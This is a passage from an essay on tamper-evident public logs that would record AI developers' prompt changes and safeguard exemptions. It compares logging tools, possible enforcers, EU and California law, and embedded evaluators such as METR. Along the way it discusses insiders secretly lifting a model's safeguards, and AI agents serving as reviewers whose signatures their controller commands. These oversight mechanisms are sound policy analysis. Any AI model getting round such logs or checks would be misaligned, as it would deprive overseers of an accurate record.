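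PunkGo stores its records in a Merkle tree, as CT logs do. When Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, the entry's inclusion proof failed, as it should. Zhang also tested PunkGo with 20 actions. It recorded the 15 that were permitted and blocked the other five, but by design it kept no record of the blocked attempts. A log meant to restrain insiders should record them too, because a failed attempt to lift a model's safeguards may be the earliest warning.

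PunkGo records actions but doesn't carry them out. When a command runs a program, the agent executes it and reports the result, and PunkGo "records what the actor claims", in Zhang's words. It guarantees a complete record only of permitted actions that agents submit.

RuntimeGuard-AI addresses a narrower gap, in which a system answers a request but crashes before storing the record. It can wait until the computer confirms that the record is stored, then return a signed receipt. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry, so the operator can't quietly drop it. But someone who controls the signing key can still suppress recent records or show different histories to people who don't compare them.

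| Design | Median delay per record | Records per second |
|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | About 390 to 450 |
| RuntimeGuard-AI, without waiting for storage | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| RuntimeGuard-AI, waiting for storage | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

Zhang and Beshane each ran their tests on a single computer, so the figures leave out network delays. PunkGo's proofs were small, at 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, but the software slowed so much as the log grew that Zhang could not complete a test with 100,000. Beshane had previously published faster results for RuntimeGuard-AI, but the released code did not reproduce them, so Beshane rebuilt the system.

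Even 242 records a second is about 21 million a day. No developer changes its prompts or grants exemptions anywhere near that often, so speed is not a serious obstacle to logging acts of authority. It could be an obstacle for a company that wants a durable record of every action by every agent.

### Who could punish a breach?

Journalists and researchers can read a public log and raise an alarm, but they can't stop a developer. Browsers can punish CAs because browsers see the certificate, can reject it automatically and don't depend on any one CA. The parties that could enforce a log for AI have only some of these advantages.

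| Possible enforcer | Can it see a breach? | Can it refuse service? | Can it withstand pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Partly. It knows how much computing power the developer uses | Yes, quickly | Less easily if it owns part of the developer |
| Large customer | Only in the service it receives | Yes, but only for itself | Yes, if it has another supplier |
| App store | Rarely. It examines the app, and the model runs elsewhere | Yes for phone apps, no for websites | Better against developers than against governments |
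| Regulator | Yes, if the law gives it access | Yes, if the law lets it block a model | Depends on its independence from the government |
| Court | Usually only after someone brings a case | It can order a developer to stop, often slowly | Yes, where judges are independent |
| Board | Yes, if managers tell it the truth | It can dismiss the chief executive | Depends on who appoints it and whom the staff support |

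Cloud providers could do the most to enforce a log without new technology. A provider might notice a training run on thousands of chips that had no log entry. It could also require attestation from each server. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the cloud companies would lose money by cutting off the developers they supply. A developer with its own data centres may not need a cloud provider.

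Large customers could require logging in their contracts and have their software refuse any server that fails attestation. This would protect the service they buy, but it wouldn't show them how the developer uses the system internally. Relying on a government to enforce logging is particularly awkward because the government may be the customer that wants an exemption kept secret.

App stores can enforce a logging rule by removing apps that break it, but they can also use that power to remove apps a government dislikes. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department demanded it.

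Boards have the clearest authority over a chief executive, but may not be able to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back with a mostly new board. Better records would have helped the board explain its decision, but would not necessarily have persuaded the staff to support it.

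**Regulators** need the power to block AI models as well as inspect them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so a shortage of testers would help the developer.

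In principle, a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, could impose the penalty. A developer would deposit money under the contract's control, and the contract would confiscate it after a breach. No chief executive could waive the penalty. However, Allen and colleagues consider blockchain enforcement of AI governance technically premature, and the contract would still depend on someone to report breaches truthfully.

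Chrome enforced Certificate Transparency for years before Firefox did, so a single enforcer can be enough to start if developers depend on it. For AI systems, the most plausible enforcer seems to be a large cloud provider or a regulator that controls access to a major market.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No law described here requires AI developers to record their acts of authority in a public append-only log. The closest European rule is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 mainly covers what happens while a system operates, and it doesn't require an outside party to hold the records or protect them from the company's own administrators.

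These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026, the start date given in Zhang's paper. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some uses in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The Act also requires companies to register most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database. The public will be able to read much of it, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Companies must also register systems that are intended for a listed use but that they decide aren't high-risk. The European Commission proposed dropping this last duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Legislators kept it but reduced the information required, as Lewis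 Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Registration lets the public see that a system exists, but it wouldn't reveal a change like the one to Grok's prompt.

The EU's AI Office comes closer to the browser's position because it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine them, and restrict or withdraw a model. The Omnibus expanded its enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office could use public log entries as leads, but it would need its own inspections to find acts that nobody had logged.

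California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. The largest must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes regular public risk reports and independent evaluators as additions to the two states' requirements.

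| Record | Who receives or keeps it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs of high-risk systems in the EU | The companies that supply or use the systems | Nothing, unless a company or authority publishes it |
| EU registration of high-risk systems | Mostly the European Commission's database | Much of it, with exceptions such as policing |
| California safety frameworks and model reports | The developer | The published versions, which may have redactions |
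| California incident reports | The state's emergency services office | Anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use in California | The state's emergency services office | Not the summaries themselves |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he proposed making such access a legal requirement, as one of five principles for US legislation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

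Under three of the five principles reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a public release, internal use or further training, but would have to follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The other two principles would slow AI development.

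All five are proposals for legislation, and none is specifically a logging rule. Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto AI regulation. Amodei also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas and to leave developers liable for harm caused by carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

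Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so METR will read it and publish its conclusions. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

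METR's access still led to a published disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. If Anthropic had logged hashes of both versions, readers could have confirmed that neither had changed, but only someone who had read both would have known that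 the public one sounded more certain.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to the people it evaluates, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection would be much weaker if a law guaranteed evaluators' access. Anthropic's June proposals address some of the others. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they include a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick a lenient one, civil penalties for false statements, and protection for whistleblowers.

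Evaluators and logs would make each other more useful. An evaluator inside the company can compare the log's entries with what the staff are doing, which readers of a public log can't. If the company later ends the evaluator's access, it still can't withdraw the entries that others have copied.

### More accomplices, and evidence for later

The best argument for logging is that an insider would need more help to abuse an AI system. Suppose a chief executive needs only one administrator to change a model secretly, and each person asked to help has a 20 per cent chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that the administrator helps and keeps quiet is 80 per cent. If two reviewers and someone at an outside log company must also cooperate, the chance that all four do so is 0.8^4, or 41 per cent. With eight people it is 17 per cent.

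Like those for inspectors, these figures depend on employees deciding independently, but a chief executive would choose the most loyal employees or tell each only part of the plan. A company that let AI agents act as reviewers could lose all of the benefit, because whoever controlled the agents would control their signatures.

A log can also affect people who would otherwise follow orders. A reviewer who signs a false entry leaves evidence that a later board, court or government can use, even if the current one doesn't care. An employee who reports the change can point to an entry that the company can no longer edit. And if the law required an entry, omitting it would be an offence, which may be easier to prove than the executive's motive.

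One objection is that exposure achieves little if the offender controls the punishment. Publicity led xAI to remove the instruction that protected Musk and Trump, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to. A leader who already controlled the police and the courts could ignore a public record, and the record would be useless as evidence if the abuse itself prevented a trial.

Logging is more promising against a rogue employee, or an executive who still answers to someone, than against a person who answers to no one. It also works better if others learn of an act before it takes effect. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, according to Stanton. A similar delay between logging a dangerous exemption and activating it would give evaluators and regulators time to object. Companies would need an exception for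 emergencies, such as an ongoing cyberattack, but an insider could falsely claim an emergency. Each use of the exception should therefore get its own public entry and a prompt review by someone the chief executive can't dismiss.
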